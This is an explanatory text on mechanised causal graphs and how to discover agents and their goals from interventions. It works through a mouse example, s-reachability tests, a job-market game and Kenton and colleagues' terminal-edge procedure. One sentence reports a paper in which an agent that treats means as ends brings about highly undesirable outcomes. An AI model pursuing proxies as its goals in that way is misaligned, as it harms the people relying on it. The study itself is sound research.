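A mechanism variable is an extra parent of one of the model's original variables, and its value is the whole rule or distribution that produces that variable. The original variables, such as actions, positions and payoffs, are called object-level variables. For the mouse on the ice, a modeller adds M_D for the choice, M_X for the final position and M_U for the utility. The value of M_D is the mouse's decision rule, M_X determines how often the mouse slips, and M_U determines how likely each square is to hold the cheese.

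The graph now has the arrows M_D → D, M_X → X and M_U → U as well as D → X → U. If the mouse adapts, the graph also needs the mechanism edges M_X → M_D and M_U → M_D, but it has neither if the mouse never adapts. A graph with ordinary variables, mechanism variables and the edges among them is called a mechanised graph. The next section explains how to decide which edges belong.

### Rules and odds as values of nodes

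Once every mechanism has a value, probabilities work as before. Writing m for the values of all the mechanism variables, Hammond and colleagues give the factorisation

P(v | m) = product over all object-level V of P(v_V | parents of V, m_V)

Decisions, chance variables and utilities all have the same kind of factor. For the mouse,

P(d, x, u | m) = P(d | m_D) × P(x | d, m_X) × P(u | x, m_U)

With r = 1, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, these factors give the same expected utility as before, 0.70. But r is now the value of a node, so it can depend on p and q.

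The domain of a mechanism variable is the set of values it can take. In Hammond and colleagues' version, these values are all the possible distributions of V given its parents. Some of these distributions are deterministic, meaning they give V a single value for each combination of its parents' values. If V has k possible values and its parents have n combinations of values, there are kⁿ deterministic distributions.

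| Mechanism | What it must specify | Deterministic values | In the mouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_D | Probability of going right | 2: always right, always left | r |
| M_X | Probability of landing on the right, for each choice | 4: chosen side, opposite side, always right, always left | p and 1 − p |
| M_U | Probability of getting cheese, for each position | 4: cheese on the right only, on the left only, on both sides, on neither | q and 1 − q |

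M_D has only two deterministic values because the mouse observes nothing before it chooses. If it could see the cheese, its rule would have to specify a choice for each of two observations, and there would be four deterministic rules: always go right, always go left, go towards the cheese, and go away from it.

The numbers p and q cover only part of the domains of M_X and M_U. No value of p describes a wind that blows the mouse to the right whatever it chooses, and no value of q describes cheese in both squares. Kenton and colleagues assume that an experimenter can set a mechanism to any deterministic function of the variable's parents, because some of their tests involve cutting a variable off from its parents. Jørgensen and colleagues allow narrower domains. For example, if a neural network makes the decision, the values of M_D can be the network's possible settings, so the domain covers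 only the rules the network can represent.

M_U combines the location of the cheese with the mouse's taste for it. Suppose a mouse dislikes cheese and gets a utility of 1 for avoiding it. With q = 0.9, its chance of getting a utility of 1 is 0.1 if it goes right and 0.9 if it goes left. A mouse that likes cheese has the same M_U when q = 0.1. To distinguish a change in taste from a change in location, the modeller has to give the cheese's location its own node and mechanism, so that M_U is just the utility function.

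The regime indicator F_D has fewer possible values than the mechanism variable M_D. F_D = right and F_D = left correspond to the two deterministic values of M_D, but all the rules the mouse might choose for itself share the single value "idle".

### From parameter graphs to mechanised games

*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; first published in 1994) introduced mechanism nodes to work out the value of getting information before making a decision. Someone deciding whether to smoke cannot first find out whether they will get lung cancer, because the answer may depend on the decision. But they could, in principle, find out how their body would respond to each choice. Heckerman and Shachter represent this response as a node with four states: cancer only with smoking, cancer only without smoking, cancer either way, and cancer in neither case. The decision and the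 node's state together determine whether the person gets cancer. A test of how susceptible the person's lung tissue is to smoke would give information about the node, and they can use the diagram to work out whether the test is worth its cost.

An ordinary diagram needs two probabilities, one for smokers and one for non-smokers, while a mechanism variable with four states needs three. Each state is also a pair of potential outcomes, which Dawid prefers to leave out of a model.

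In the later work, the value of a mechanism variable is usually a distribution instead of a single response, so it contains less information. For example, the ice could behave in two different ways that both give M_X with p = 0.75. On each run, it might send the mouse to its chosen side with probability 0.75 and to the opposite side with probability 0.25. Or it might send the mouse to its chosen side with probability 0.5, sweep it right with probability 0.25, and sweep it left with probability 0.25, whatever the mouse chose. In both cases, a mouse that chooses right lands on the right 75% of the time, and a mouse that chooses left lands there 25% of the time. Heckerman and Shachter's node would have a different distribution in the two cases, but M_X has the same value.

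Dawid's 2002 parameter graph is closer to the modern version. Each variable has an extra parent containing the parameters of its distribution. According to Kenton and colleagues, Dawid acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but did not study those links. Without them, changing q does not change M_D, so the graph describes only a mouse that does not adapt.

Hammond and colleagues add the missing links in what they call a mechanised game. They start from a causal game, in which the modeller has already labelled the decisions and utilities and assigned them to agents. Mechanism edges can only point to decision rules. All other mechanisms have fixed values, which every agent knows. A rationality relation for each decision specifies which rules the agent may choose, given the other mechanisms. It has to be a relation because several rules may be acceptable. When q = 0.5, for example,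 going right and going left both give an expected utility of 0.5, so every r from 0 to 1 is a best response.

Kenton and colleagues' mechanised structural causal models do not label variables as decisions or utilities. The modeller starts with a list of object-level variables, each with one mechanism, and any mechanism may respond to any other. In the mouse example, an experimenter would find that M_D changes when M_X or M_U does, but not the other way round, and would use further tests to conclude that D is a decision and U is the mouse's utility. To handle ties such as q = 0.5, Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent always picks the same rule from any set of equally good ones. Jørgensen and colleagues also use functions instead of relations, so each mechanism has a single value once the others are fixed.

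In the mouse example, the two approaches give the same graph. Hammond and colleagues' version suits a modeller who knows who the players are and what they want, as in an auction or a board game. Kenton and colleagues' version is for cases where that is unclear, but it depends on strong assumptions about agents, such as that they respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms.

### Measuring and setting a mechanism

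A single choice doesn't reveal a decision rule, so Kenton and colleagues explain mechanisms in terms of repeated play. An experimenter puts the mouse on the ice repeatedly, and the mouse can adjust its rule using only what happened in earlier rounds. To measure M_D, the experimenter waits until the mouse's behaviour has settled and then counts how often it goes to the right. An exact measurement would take infinitely many rounds.

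Measuring M_X can require intervention as well as observation. If a mouse has learned to choose right every time, observing it provides no data on what happens after it chooses left. Unless the experimenter assumes that slipping is equally likely in both directions, they have to make the mouse choose left in some rounds.

To set a mechanism, the experimenter changes it in every round, so that the mouse can learn about the change. An intervention on an object-level variable affects only one round, after learning is complete, and leaves all the mechanisms unchanged. For example, if the experimenter carries a trained mouse to the left-hand square, it finds the cheese there with probability 0.1, but its rule is still to go right.

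When q changes from 0.9 to 0.1, the answer for the mouse depends on how many rounds the change affects. The answer is 0.70 if the change applies to every round, and 0.30 if it applies only to one round after training. Kenton and colleagues note that one can also treat a one-round change as a change to the mechanism that affects only the variable it controls, not the other mechanisms.

Agents don't always need many rounds to learn about a change. Telling a person about it may be enough. The agent mainly needs to be able to take the change into account before settling on a rule.

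### Deriving the graph from two rounds of play

The edge M_U → M_D can seem to run backwards in time, because the mouse chooses before it finds the cheese. Kenton and colleagues use a bandit problem to show where such an edge comes from, in which a program repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and receives a reward after each choice.

Let A1 and A2 be the arms it chooses in two rounds, and let U1 and U2 be the rewards. The object-level arrows are A1 → U1 and A2 → U2, and each of the four variables has a mechanism. The program bases its second-round rule on what happened in the first round, so there are also arrows from A1 and U1 to M_A2. Every arrow runs forward in time. Two steps reduce this to a graph of a single round:

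1. Marginalise A1 and U1, which means removing them but keeping any influence that passed through them. The path M_U1 → U1 → M_A2 becomes the direct edge M_U1 → M_A2.
2. Merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, so that M_A1 and M_A2 become M_A, and M_U1 and M_U2 become M_U. Observing M_A means observing the second-round rule, while setting M_A means setting the rule in both rounds.

The resulting graph has the arrows A → U, M_A → A, M_U → U and M_U → M_A. The last arrow, which seemed to run backwards, means that the reward odds in earlier rounds affect the decision rule in later ones.

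An example shows why setting M_U must mean changing both rounds. Suppose the left arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the right arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. The program picks an arm at random in the first round, then stays with it if it gets a reward and switches otherwise. It then chooses the left arm in the second round with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and its expected second-round reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

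If somebody swaps the odds in both rounds, the program chooses the right arm with probability 0.8, and its expected reward is again 0.68. If they swap the odds only in the second round, it still chooses the left arm with probability 0.8, and its expected reward falls to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Only the first change is an intervention on the merged M_U.

The merger loses some information, because the first-round choice also affects the second-round rule through the path M_A1 → A1 → M_A2. After merging, this path would become an arrow from M_A to itself, which Kenton and colleagues do not allow. Leaving the arrow out is reasonable if the program would eventually settle on the same rule from any starting point. A program that can get stuck on a bad arm after an unlucky start needs a more detailed model.

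Repeated play also suggests how to tell object-level variables from mechanism variables. A variable is object-level if it can vary from round to round, and a mechanism if it stays the same across rounds once learning has finished. Mixing up the two can cause confusion. Kenton and colleagues report that this happened when an earlier paper drew a policy so that it looked like an object-level variable.

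### How the choice of variables changes the answer

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show that a variable can count as a decision in one model and not in another. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a factory builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's reading is either correct or not (C). The full graph is B → T → C. Three modellers might include different parts of it:

| Variables included | Mechanism edges | Decision | Utility |
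|---|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | M_T → M_B, M_C → M_B | B | C |
| T and C | M_C → M_T | T | C |
| B and T | M_T → M_B | B | T |

The first modeller finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the factory read blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on a different scale. The blueprint is therefore the decision, and the goal is a correct reading. The second modeller leaves the blueprint out of the model and finds that a change of scale leads to a different thermometer, so the thermometer appears to be the decision. The third leaves out the reading and concludes that the designer's goal is to produce a certain kind of thermometer.

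These results don't conflict, because M_T has different meanings in the first two models. In the model with the blueprint, M_T is the factory's process for turning a blueprint into a thermometer, which doesn't depend on the temperature scale. In the model without it, M_T is the overall distribution of thermometers built, which reflects the designer's choices as well as the factory's process. In general, leaving out a decision may make its children look like decisions, and leaving out a utility may make its parents look like utilities.

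A modeller therefore has to choose the variables before asking which of them are decisions. Kenton and colleagues advise including the things an agent might influence or care about. The possible values of each variable should cover every case without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out a value of another. It should also be clear how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism.

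### Mechanisms that nobody can set

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. If nobody can set a mechanism, and the only evidence about it comes from the variable it is supposed to control, one can object that the modeller just invented it and that an arrow from it to the variable has no meaning. On this view, only somebody's belief about the mechanism really exists. That belief comes from watching the variable, so the arrow should go from the variable to the belief. In the mouse example, the nodes for p and q would represent what the mouse has learned, with arrows from X and U into them.

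The objection fails for the mouse because an experimenter can set p by changing the ice and q by changing how often the cheese goes on the right. These are facts about the experiment, whatever the mouse believes. The mouse also forms beliefs by observing outcomes, but repeated play already accounts for this. In the bandit derivation, the arrows from A1 and U1 to M_A2 represent the program learning from results. They run from one round's outcomes to the next round's rule, while the arrow M_U1 → U1 runs from the odds to the reward within a round. Both sets of arrows are correct, but the finished graph shows only one because marginalising removes the first-round outcomes.

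The objection has more force for a decision that someone makes only once, or for a person's tastes that no one knows how to change. Heckerman and Shachter would accept a mechanism nobody can observe, provided that a clairvoyant could say which state it was in. That standard makes the node's states well defined. But an edge from one mechanism to another is a claim about what would happen to the second if the first changed, and knowing the first's actual state doesn't settle that. Kenton and colleagues allow thought experiments as well as real ones. A thought experiment about retraining a program in a different environment replaces a test that someone could run, but one about a single historical decision may just repeat the modeller's assumptions.

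Dawid warns against "reification", the mistake of treating a feature of a diagram as if it must correspond to something in the world. The arrow from a mechanism to its own variable is easy to misread this way, because it is there by definition and no experiment could show that it should be absent. Experiments can test only claims about the other arrows, such as whether M_D responds to M_U.

Agents that can change their rule during a round cause a different problem, because the repeated-play reading assumes that rules change only between rounds. A person may abandon a rule after one surprising event, and other people may anticipate this when they choose their own rules. A modeller can sometimes handle this by including the event as an observation, so that the decision rule already specifies how to respond to it. If the event leads the person to consider options that the model left out, the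 modeller has to change the model.

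## Deciding which mechanisms a decision rule responds to

A decision rule could respond to every other mechanism in the model, as the adapting mouse's rule does, but in larger models it often doesn't depend on many of them. Which mechanism edges to keep depends on how the agent picks its rule and on the arrows among the object-level variables. A modeller can often identify these edges without knowing any probabilities or payoffs.

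### Rationality relations

Write R_D(m) for the set of decision rules that the rationality relation at decision D allows when the other mechanisms have the values m. Hammond and colleagues require this set to contain at least one rule for every m. The main case is best response:

R_D(m) = the decision rules for D that maximise the agent's expected utility, given m

For the mouse, going right gives (2p − 1)(2q − 1) more expected utility than going left, so the set depends only on the sign of that product:

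| (2p − 1)(2q − 1) | Acceptable values of r |
|---|---|
| Positive | 1 only |
| Negative | 0 only |
| Zero | Anything from 0 to 1 |

The product is also positive when p and q are both below 0.5. The mouse then usually slips to the side it didn't choose, and the cheese is usually on the left, so the mouse does best by choosing the right side.

Other relations can describe an agent that settles for "good enough", accepting any rule whose expected utility is within some margin of the best. With a margin of 0.1, p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, such a mouse accepts any r of at least 0.75, because at r = 0.75 its expected utility is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.1 below the best. A relation can also describe an agent that always chooses at random.

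A policy profile that satisfies every rationality relation is a rational outcome. If every relation requires a best response and each agent has only one decision, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. If an agent has several decisions, the rational outcomes and the Nash equilibria can differ, because each relation considers only one decision rule. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B twice, without observing the first choice when making the second, and gets 1 for choosing A twice, 2 for choosing B twice and 0 otherwise. Choosing A twice satisfies both relations, since changing either choice alone would give 0, but the agent would get 2 by changing both.

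The mechanism M_V is relevant to M_D if changing only M_V can change the set R_D(m). For the best-responding mouse, moving q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the set from {1} to {0}, and so does moving p from 0.75 to 0.25. Both mechanisms are therefore relevant. A relevant mechanism can also change without affecting the set. Moving q from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the set at {1}, and if p is 0.5, no change in q affects the set because the mouse has no control over where it lands.

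### The s-reachability test

Koller and Milch devised a test for relevance that uses only the graph. They applied it to other decision rules, and later work extends it to the mechanisms of chance and utility variables. To find out whether M_V can matter to the rule at D:

1. List the utility nodes that belong to the agent making decision D and are descendants of D.
2. Add a new parent V̂ to V, with no other edges.
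3. Check whether D and its parents together d-separate V̂ from all the listed utility nodes.
4. If they don't, V is s-reachable from D, and the mechanised graph gets the edge M_V → M_D.

The reason it works is that an agent who has made some observations wants the action d with the highest value of

Σ_u u × P(u | d, observations)

where u is the total of the listed utilities. The agent's other utilities drop out because D cannot affect them. So M_V matters only if it can change P(u | d, observations). The new parent V̂ stands for M_V, and the d-separation check in step 3 asks whether such a change is possible.

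The mouse observes nothing, so the test conditions only on D. The path X̂ → X → U is open for M_X, and the path Û → U is open for M_U. The test therefore gives both edges, which agrees with the calculation from p and q.

If the cheese's location has its own node C, and the mouse sees it before choosing, the graph has the arrows C → D, C → U and D → X → U, and the test conditions on both D and C. Every path from Ĉ to U passes through C, so conditioning on C blocks them all, and M_C gets no edge to M_D. This is right for a mouse that always responds sensibly to what it sees. As long as it usually lands on the side it chooses, it should choose the side with the cheese, however often the cheese is on the right. M_X keeps its edge to M_D, because a mouse that usually slipped to the opposite side should choose the side without the cheese.

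Koller and Milch prove that the test is sound, meaning that if V is not s-reachable, its mechanism doesn't matter, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that if V is s-reachable, its mechanism matters for at least one choice of probabilities and payoffs on that graph. A model with particular numbers may therefore have edges that make no difference, as when p is fixed at 0.5. For decision rules alone, the time to find all the edges grows with the square of the number of nodes.

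Relevance can run in only one direction. When Alice considers poisoning Bob's tree, she needs to know his rule for calling the tree doctor, because it affects how likely the tree is to die. Bob doesn't need to know her rule for poisoning, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and knowing whether she poisoned it wouldn't help him predict any better whether it will die. Two agents' rules aren't always relevant to each other when they move at the same time, either. If Bob's action has no effect on Alice's utility, she can ignore his rule even though she can't see what he does.

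### Situations that never arise

Best response requires a looser test. It keeps every edge that s-reachability finds, and adds M_V → M_D if V̂ is d-connected to any of D's parents without conditioning on any variables, because M_V can then affect what the agent observes. However, if the agent has no utility downstream of D, every rule is equally good and no mechanism is relevant.

For the mouse that can see the cheese, the path Ĉ → C is open, so this test adds the edge M_C → M_D. Suppose p = 0.75 and the cheese is always on the right (q = 1). Going towards the cheese and always going right are then both best responses, each with an expected utility of 0.75, because the mouse never sees cheese on the left. If q falls to 0.9, always going right gives only 0.70 and is no longer a best response.

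In general, the edges that only the looser test finds arise because expected utility does not depend on what an agent would do in a situation with probability zero. A best response may therefore include any choice there, however bad. Changing which situations have positive probability changes which choices affect expected utility. For the mouse that can see the cheese, the set of best responses is the same for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

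Koller and Milch's original definition of relevance has the same problem. Under it, one decision relies on another if some rule for the first is optimal before a change in the second's rule but not after it. If the tree gets sick only when Alice poisons it, and she never does, then any plan for a sick tree is optimal for Bob. Some of those plans stop being optimal once she starts, so Bob's rule would count as relying on hers, although there is no dependence according to the graphical test. The definition needs an extra condition: after the change, no optimal rule agrees with the old one in every situation that could arise before the change. Hammond and colleagues include a version of this condition, but theirs refers to the situations that can arise after the change, which makes it redundant.

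Which test to use depends on the kind of agent being modelled. S-reachability suits an agent that would choose well in every situation, including those that never arise, which game theorists associate with subgame-perfect reasoning. Kenton and colleagues assume agents of this kind. The best-response test is more realistic for a program that learns only from what happens to it. If the cheese was always on the right in training, training doesn't determine what the program does when it first sees cheese on the left. An agent that accepts a good-enough rule may also neglect rare situations. If a mouse that can see the cheese accepts any rule within 0.1 of the best, always going right is acceptable at q = 0.9, because it falls only 0.05 short of the best rule. At q = 0.7 it falls 0.15 short, so the mouse can no longer ignore cheese on the left.

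Hammond and colleagues describe how to build a test for other relations. The modeller finds the smallest set of probabilities that determines which rules are acceptable, then checks whether M_V can change any of those probabilities. For s-reachability, the set contains only the probabilities of utilities given the action and observations. For best response, it also contains the probabilities of the observations.

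### The job-market game

In the game that Hammond and colleagues use to compare the tests, a worker is either hard-working or lazy (T) and decides whether to go to university (E). A firm sees the worker's education but not their type, and decides whether to hire them (H). A job is worth 5 to the worker. University costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one, −1 for rejecting a hard one and 0 for rejecting a lazy one. Each cell gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's:

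| Type | University? | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working | No | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy | Yes | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy | No | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The information edges are T → E and E → H. The worker's utility U_W has parents T, E and H, and the firm's utility U_F has parents T and H. Four mechanisms could matter to each rule, so there are eight possible edges. The tests give:

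| Mechanism | Edge to the worker's rule M_E? | Edge to the firm's rule M_H? |
|---|---|---|
| M_T (the share of hard workers) | Best response only | Both tests |
| M_E (the worker's rule) | – | Both tests |
| M_H (the firm's rule) | Both tests | – |
| M_UW (the worker's payoffs) | Both tests | Neither test |
| M_UF (the firm's payoffs) | Neither test | Both tests |

The worker's rule depends on the firm's because university benefits the worker only if it raises the chance of a job by enough. Suppose the firm hires graduates with probability a and others with probability b. A hard worker gains from university if 5(a − b) > 1, so a − b must exceed 0.2. For a lazy worker, it must exceed 0.4. Neither threshold depends on the share of hard workers, because workers know their own type. In the graph, the test for the worker conditions on T, which blocks every path from T̂ to U_W.

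Best response adds the edge M_T → M_E because the worker observes T. Suppose the firm hires only graduates. If there are both hard-working and lazy workers, the only best response is for both types to go to university. If every worker is hard-working, the rule's instruction for lazy workers never applies, so "go if hard-working, stay away if lazy" is also a best response.

The firm still needs to know the worker's rule, even though it sees whether the worker went to university. Let x be the probability that a worker is hard-working, given their education. Hiring gives the firm 3x − 2(1 − x) = 5x − 2 on average, and rejecting gives −x, so it should hire if x is above 1/3. Suppose 20% of workers are hard-working. If only they go to university, x is 1 for a graduate, and the firm should hire. If everybody goes, x is 0.2, and it should reject. In the graph, E is a collider on the path Ê → E ←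 T → U_F, so observing E opens the path. Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game. A player who sees an opponent bet, but not the opponent's card, has to know when the opponent bets in order to judge what the bet implies about the card.

A missing edge rules out only a direct dependence. Once the firm's rule is fixed, the firm's payoffs don't matter to the worker. But if lazy employees became more costly, the firm might change its rule, and the worker might then respond to the new rule, along the path M_UF → M_H → M_E. The share of hard workers can affect the worker's rule in the same indirect way, even under s-reachability. The two rules depend on each other, so the mechanised graph has a cycle.

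### How the information edges affect the result

Both tests take the information edges as given, and an edge that an agent has no reason to use can still create dependencies between rules. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, describe a robot that wants to eat at the same restaurant as a movie star, who only cares about the food. The robot knows which of two restaurants has better food. The star doesn't, but sees where the robot goes before choosing. The robot's choice is a collider between the robot's mechanism and food quality, so observing it opens a path from that mechanism to the star's utility. The star's rule therefore depends on the robot's. For example, if the robot goes to the restaurant with better food, the star should follow it.

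The robot, however, gains nothing by using its knowledge. The star can't see which food is better, so the food can affect where the star goes only through the robot's choice. Milch and Koller call an observation ignorable if, whatever the other decision rules are, the agent has a best rule that doesn't use it. Removing the information edge from the food to the robot also removes the mechanism edge from the robot's rule to the star's, because the robot's choice then carries no information about the food.

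They prove that such removals are safe, in the sense that any Nash equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. But the smaller game may have fewer equilibria. In the original game, the robot can go to the better restaurant and the star can follow, which gives both of them what they want. This is an equilibrium because the robot is indifferent between the restaurants if the star always follows, so it may choose based on the food. After the removal, neither of them can base a choice on the food. A modeller who deletes the edge to simplify the graph therefore rules out this equilibrium before solving the game.

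### Independent causal mechanisms

Edges between mechanisms conflict with a principle that many researchers in machine learning rely on, called independent causal mechanisms. As Kenton and colleagues state it, the principle has two parts:

- Changing one variable's mechanism does not change any other mechanism.
- Knowing one mechanism gives no information about any other.

The first part of the principle is the familiar assumption of autonomy, and the second part goes further. In the standard example, countries differ in how much high ground they have, but the physical law relating altitude to temperature is the same everywhere, and we can't learn anything about a country's mountains from the law. Researchers have used the principle to guide methods for learning causal graphs and for reinforcement learning, and astronomers have used it to search for planets outside the solar system.

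The adapting mouse violates both parts of the principle. Changing q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the mouse's decision rule. If we know that p is above 0.5 and see that a trained mouse always goes right, we can infer that q is at least 0.5. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a mechanism violates the principle if it is an agent's decision rule or is strategically relevant to one. They expect this to cause problems with sociological data and with data from reinforcement-learning agents during training.

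A method that treats mechanisms as independent could infer a false arrow when a decision rule responds to another mechanism. In an invented example, two laboratories run the mouse experiment with p = 0.75, one with q = 0.9 and the other with q = 0.1. Each mouse has learned the cheese odds in its own laboratory, so the first always chooses right, the second always chooses left, and both get the cheese 70% of the time. When the method compares the two datasets, it ranks explanations with one changed mechanism above those with two, because independent mechanisms are unlikely to change together. The true graph, D → X → U, requires two changes, one in the mouse's rule and one in the cheese odds. If a false arrow D → U is added, a change in the mouse's rule alone can explain the difference, because the model can then treat the cheese as usually being on whichever side the mouse chooses. That model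 predicts that the first mouse would still get the cheese 70% of the time if someone made it choose left, but the true figure is 30%.

The presence of an agent doesn't always cause this problem. If the mouse's rule were fixed, q could change without affecting it. A best-responding mouse would also keep its rule if q changed from 0.9 to 0.8. The mouse that can see the cheese needs no new rule when the odds change, provided it already chooses well wherever the cheese is. The principle fails in a dataset only if some relevant mechanism changed enough to matter and the agent had a chance to adapt. Kenton and colleagues hope that finding the mechanism edges will let researchers keep the principle for the rest of the system. In the mouse example, an analyst could still treat p and q as independent of each other, while letting the decision rule respond to both.

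In *Decision making, symmetry and structure*, Johnston, Ong and Williamson (2025) use the principle for a different purpose. They ask when a person may treat an ordinary action as an intervention on a variable in a causal graph learned from data. In their example, a novelist wants to know whether romance or science fiction would sell better, and has data on each book's genre, its first-year sales and the average sales of its author's earlier books. Choosing to write a romance isn't obviously the same as do(genre = romance), because a novelist used to science fiction might write a bad romance.

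Their argument assumes that other people have already taken every action open to the novelist, in every circumstance the novelist might face, and that the data include the results. It also requires a particular conditional independence to hold in the data, and assumes that this independence does not result from mechanisms that happen to be finely adjusted to one another. Johnston and colleagues support this last assumption with a version of the independence principle, on which mechanisms are at least not deterministically dependent on one another.

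A best-responding agent with a fixed way of breaking ties is an exception, because its decision rule is a function of the other mechanisms. The novelist's data may well come from agents somewhat like this, since other authors presumably chose their genres with sales in mind. If so, the independence principle can't support the argument's last step. The novelist's choice might still have the same effect as the intervention, because readers may treat one more romance as they treated the earlier ones. But the novelist would need a different reason to think so.

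## Telling ends from means with terminal edges

An adapting mouse's decision rule responds to both the ice and the cheese odds, so the mechanised graph has an edge to the rule from each. Those two edges don't show that the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its position only as a way of getting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an everyday example of this problem, in which an AI assistant has to work out whether someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream enjoys vegetables more or is eating them for their health. The paper also gives a simple example in which an agent that treats means as ends brings about highly undesirable outcomes.

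One way to tell whether someone chooses something for its own sake or as a means to an end is to break the link between the means and the end. If a person who eats vegetables hears that they are no healthier than ice cream and then switches to ice cream, they were probably eating vegetables for their health. Kenton and colleagues apply the same idea to mechanised graphs.

### Breaking a link in a way the agent can learn about

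A structural mechanism intervention sets a variable's mechanism so that the variable ignores its object-level parents. Setting M_V to m is structural if

P(v | parents of V, do(M_V = m)) = P(v | do(M_V = m))

V can still be random. If q = 0.5, for instance, the mouse finds cheese half the time in either square, so U does not depend on X. Putting cheese in both squares every time also makes U independent of X. Like any change to a mechanism, the intervention applies in every round, so the mouse can learn about it.

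To cut a variable off from its children, the experimenter applies a structural mechanism intervention to each child. A mechanism edge M_W → M_V is terminal if it passes two checks:

- **Goal check:** M_V can still respond to M_W after the experimenter cuts W off from its children.
- **Decision check:** M_V never responds to M_W after the experimenter cuts V off from its children.

We first check the edge from position, M_X → M_D. The only child of X is U, so the experimenter sets q to 0.5. With q at 0.5, going right has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so does going left. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, both expected utilities are still 0.5. The mouse has no reason to change its rule, so the edge fails the goal check and is not terminal.

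For the edge from the cheese, M_U → M_D, the goal check cuts nothing because U has no children. With p = 0.75, lowering q from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the best rule from always right to always left, so the edge passes. For the decision check, suppose the experimenter makes the mouse land on the right 60% of the time whatever it chooses. Both choices then give 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 when q is 0.9, and 0.42 when q is 0.1. The mouse does worse after the change but can do nothing about it, so its rule stays the same and the edge is terminal.

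The result would be different for a mouse that also liked the right-hand square for its warmth and got an extra 0.5 for ending up there. With q at 0.5 and p at 0.75, going right gives 0.875 and going left gives 0.625. When p is 0.25, the two values are swapped. The rule still responds to p after the cut, so M_X → M_D is now correctly identified as terminal.

*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, describes terminal edges using only the goal check. An invented example shows why the decision check is also needed. Suppose the machine that places the cheese also lights a lamp at random in a fraction q of rounds, and the lamp affects nothing. The lamp's mechanism responds to M_U, and this edge passes the goal check because U has no children. But the edge fails the decision check, because the lamp's mechanism responds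 even though the lamp has no children, so the response is not for the sake of anything the lamp brings about.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent by this kind of response. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

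A terminal edge identifies the variable an agent cares about, but not which of its values the agent prefers. If U recorded whether the mouse got the cheese, a mouse that avoided cheese would produce the same edges as one that sought it.

### From experiments to a game graph

The discovery procedure starts from a list of object-level variables and their mechanisms, with a way to measure and set each one. It then has three steps:

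1. Find the edges with leave-one-out tests. For each ordered pair of variables W and V, fix all the others, change W, and see whether the distribution of V changes. Draw W → V if it changes for at least one setting of the others. Stop with an error if an object-level variable affects a mechanism, or if an object-level variable does not have exactly one mechanism as a parent.
2. Apply the goal check and the decision check to every mechanism edge, and mark the terminal ones.
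3. For every terminal edge M_W → M_V, label V a decision and W a utility. All other variables are chance variables. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through others, ignoring direction.

Removing the mechanism variables then leaves an ordinary game graph. If the system contains no agents, there are no terminal edges, and the result is an ordinary causal graph.

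The whole test for the mouse fits in one table if the experimenter uses only deterministic mechanisms. The table shows the choice the mouse settles on under each combination of mechanisms, assuming it goes right when both choices are equally good. Stars mark these ties.

| Where the mouse lands | Cheese on right only | Cheese on left only | Cheese on both sides | No cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
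| Chosen side | Right | Left | Right* | Right* |
| Opposite side | Left | Right | Right* | Right* |
| Always right | Right* | Right* | Right* | Right* |
| Always left | Right* | Right* | Right* | Right* |

The choice varies down the column where cheese is only on the right, so there is an edge M_X → M_D. It also varies along the top row, so there is an edge M_U → M_D. With cheese on both sides or on neither, U does not depend on X, and the choice is the same in every row, so M_X → M_D fails the goal check. In the bottom two rows, X does not depend on D, and the choice is the same in every column, so M_U → M_D passes the decision check. D is therefore a decision, U is the mouse's utility, and X is a chance variable.

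### What the correctness proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that the procedure recovers the true game graph under five assumptions.

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's and containing at least one decision and one utility. Here a decision connects to a utility if a directed path runs from the decision to the utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities. The procedure uses connections to tell agents apart, so it would mistake one agent with two unrelated tasks for two agents.
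2. Every agent plays a best response in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms. This ensures that agents learn about each change and respond whenever it affects what they should do.
3. Each agent breaks ties in a fixed order. Otherwise, a mouse facing q = 0.5 might happen to switch sides when p changed, and its position would look like a goal.
4. Only decision rules have incoming terminal edges. This is a weak version of the independence principle. It allows the lamp's mechanism to depend on the cheese odds, but no chance variable may have a mechanism that behaves like a decision rule.
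5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents. This makes it possible to test a link that is normally too weak to affect the agent's choice.

The proof uses the last assumption to set up an extreme experiment in which each variable on a path from a decision to a utility copies the one before it, and no other variable depends on the decision. The agent then fully controls its utility and chooses the action that makes it 1. Reversing the final function makes the agent choose the other action, which reveals the edge. For the mouse, this means setting p to 1 and changing q from 1 to 0. Conversely, if W is not a utility, it can affect the agent's utility only through its children. Cutting the children off from W leaves the agent no reason to respond to M_W, so the edge fails the goal check.

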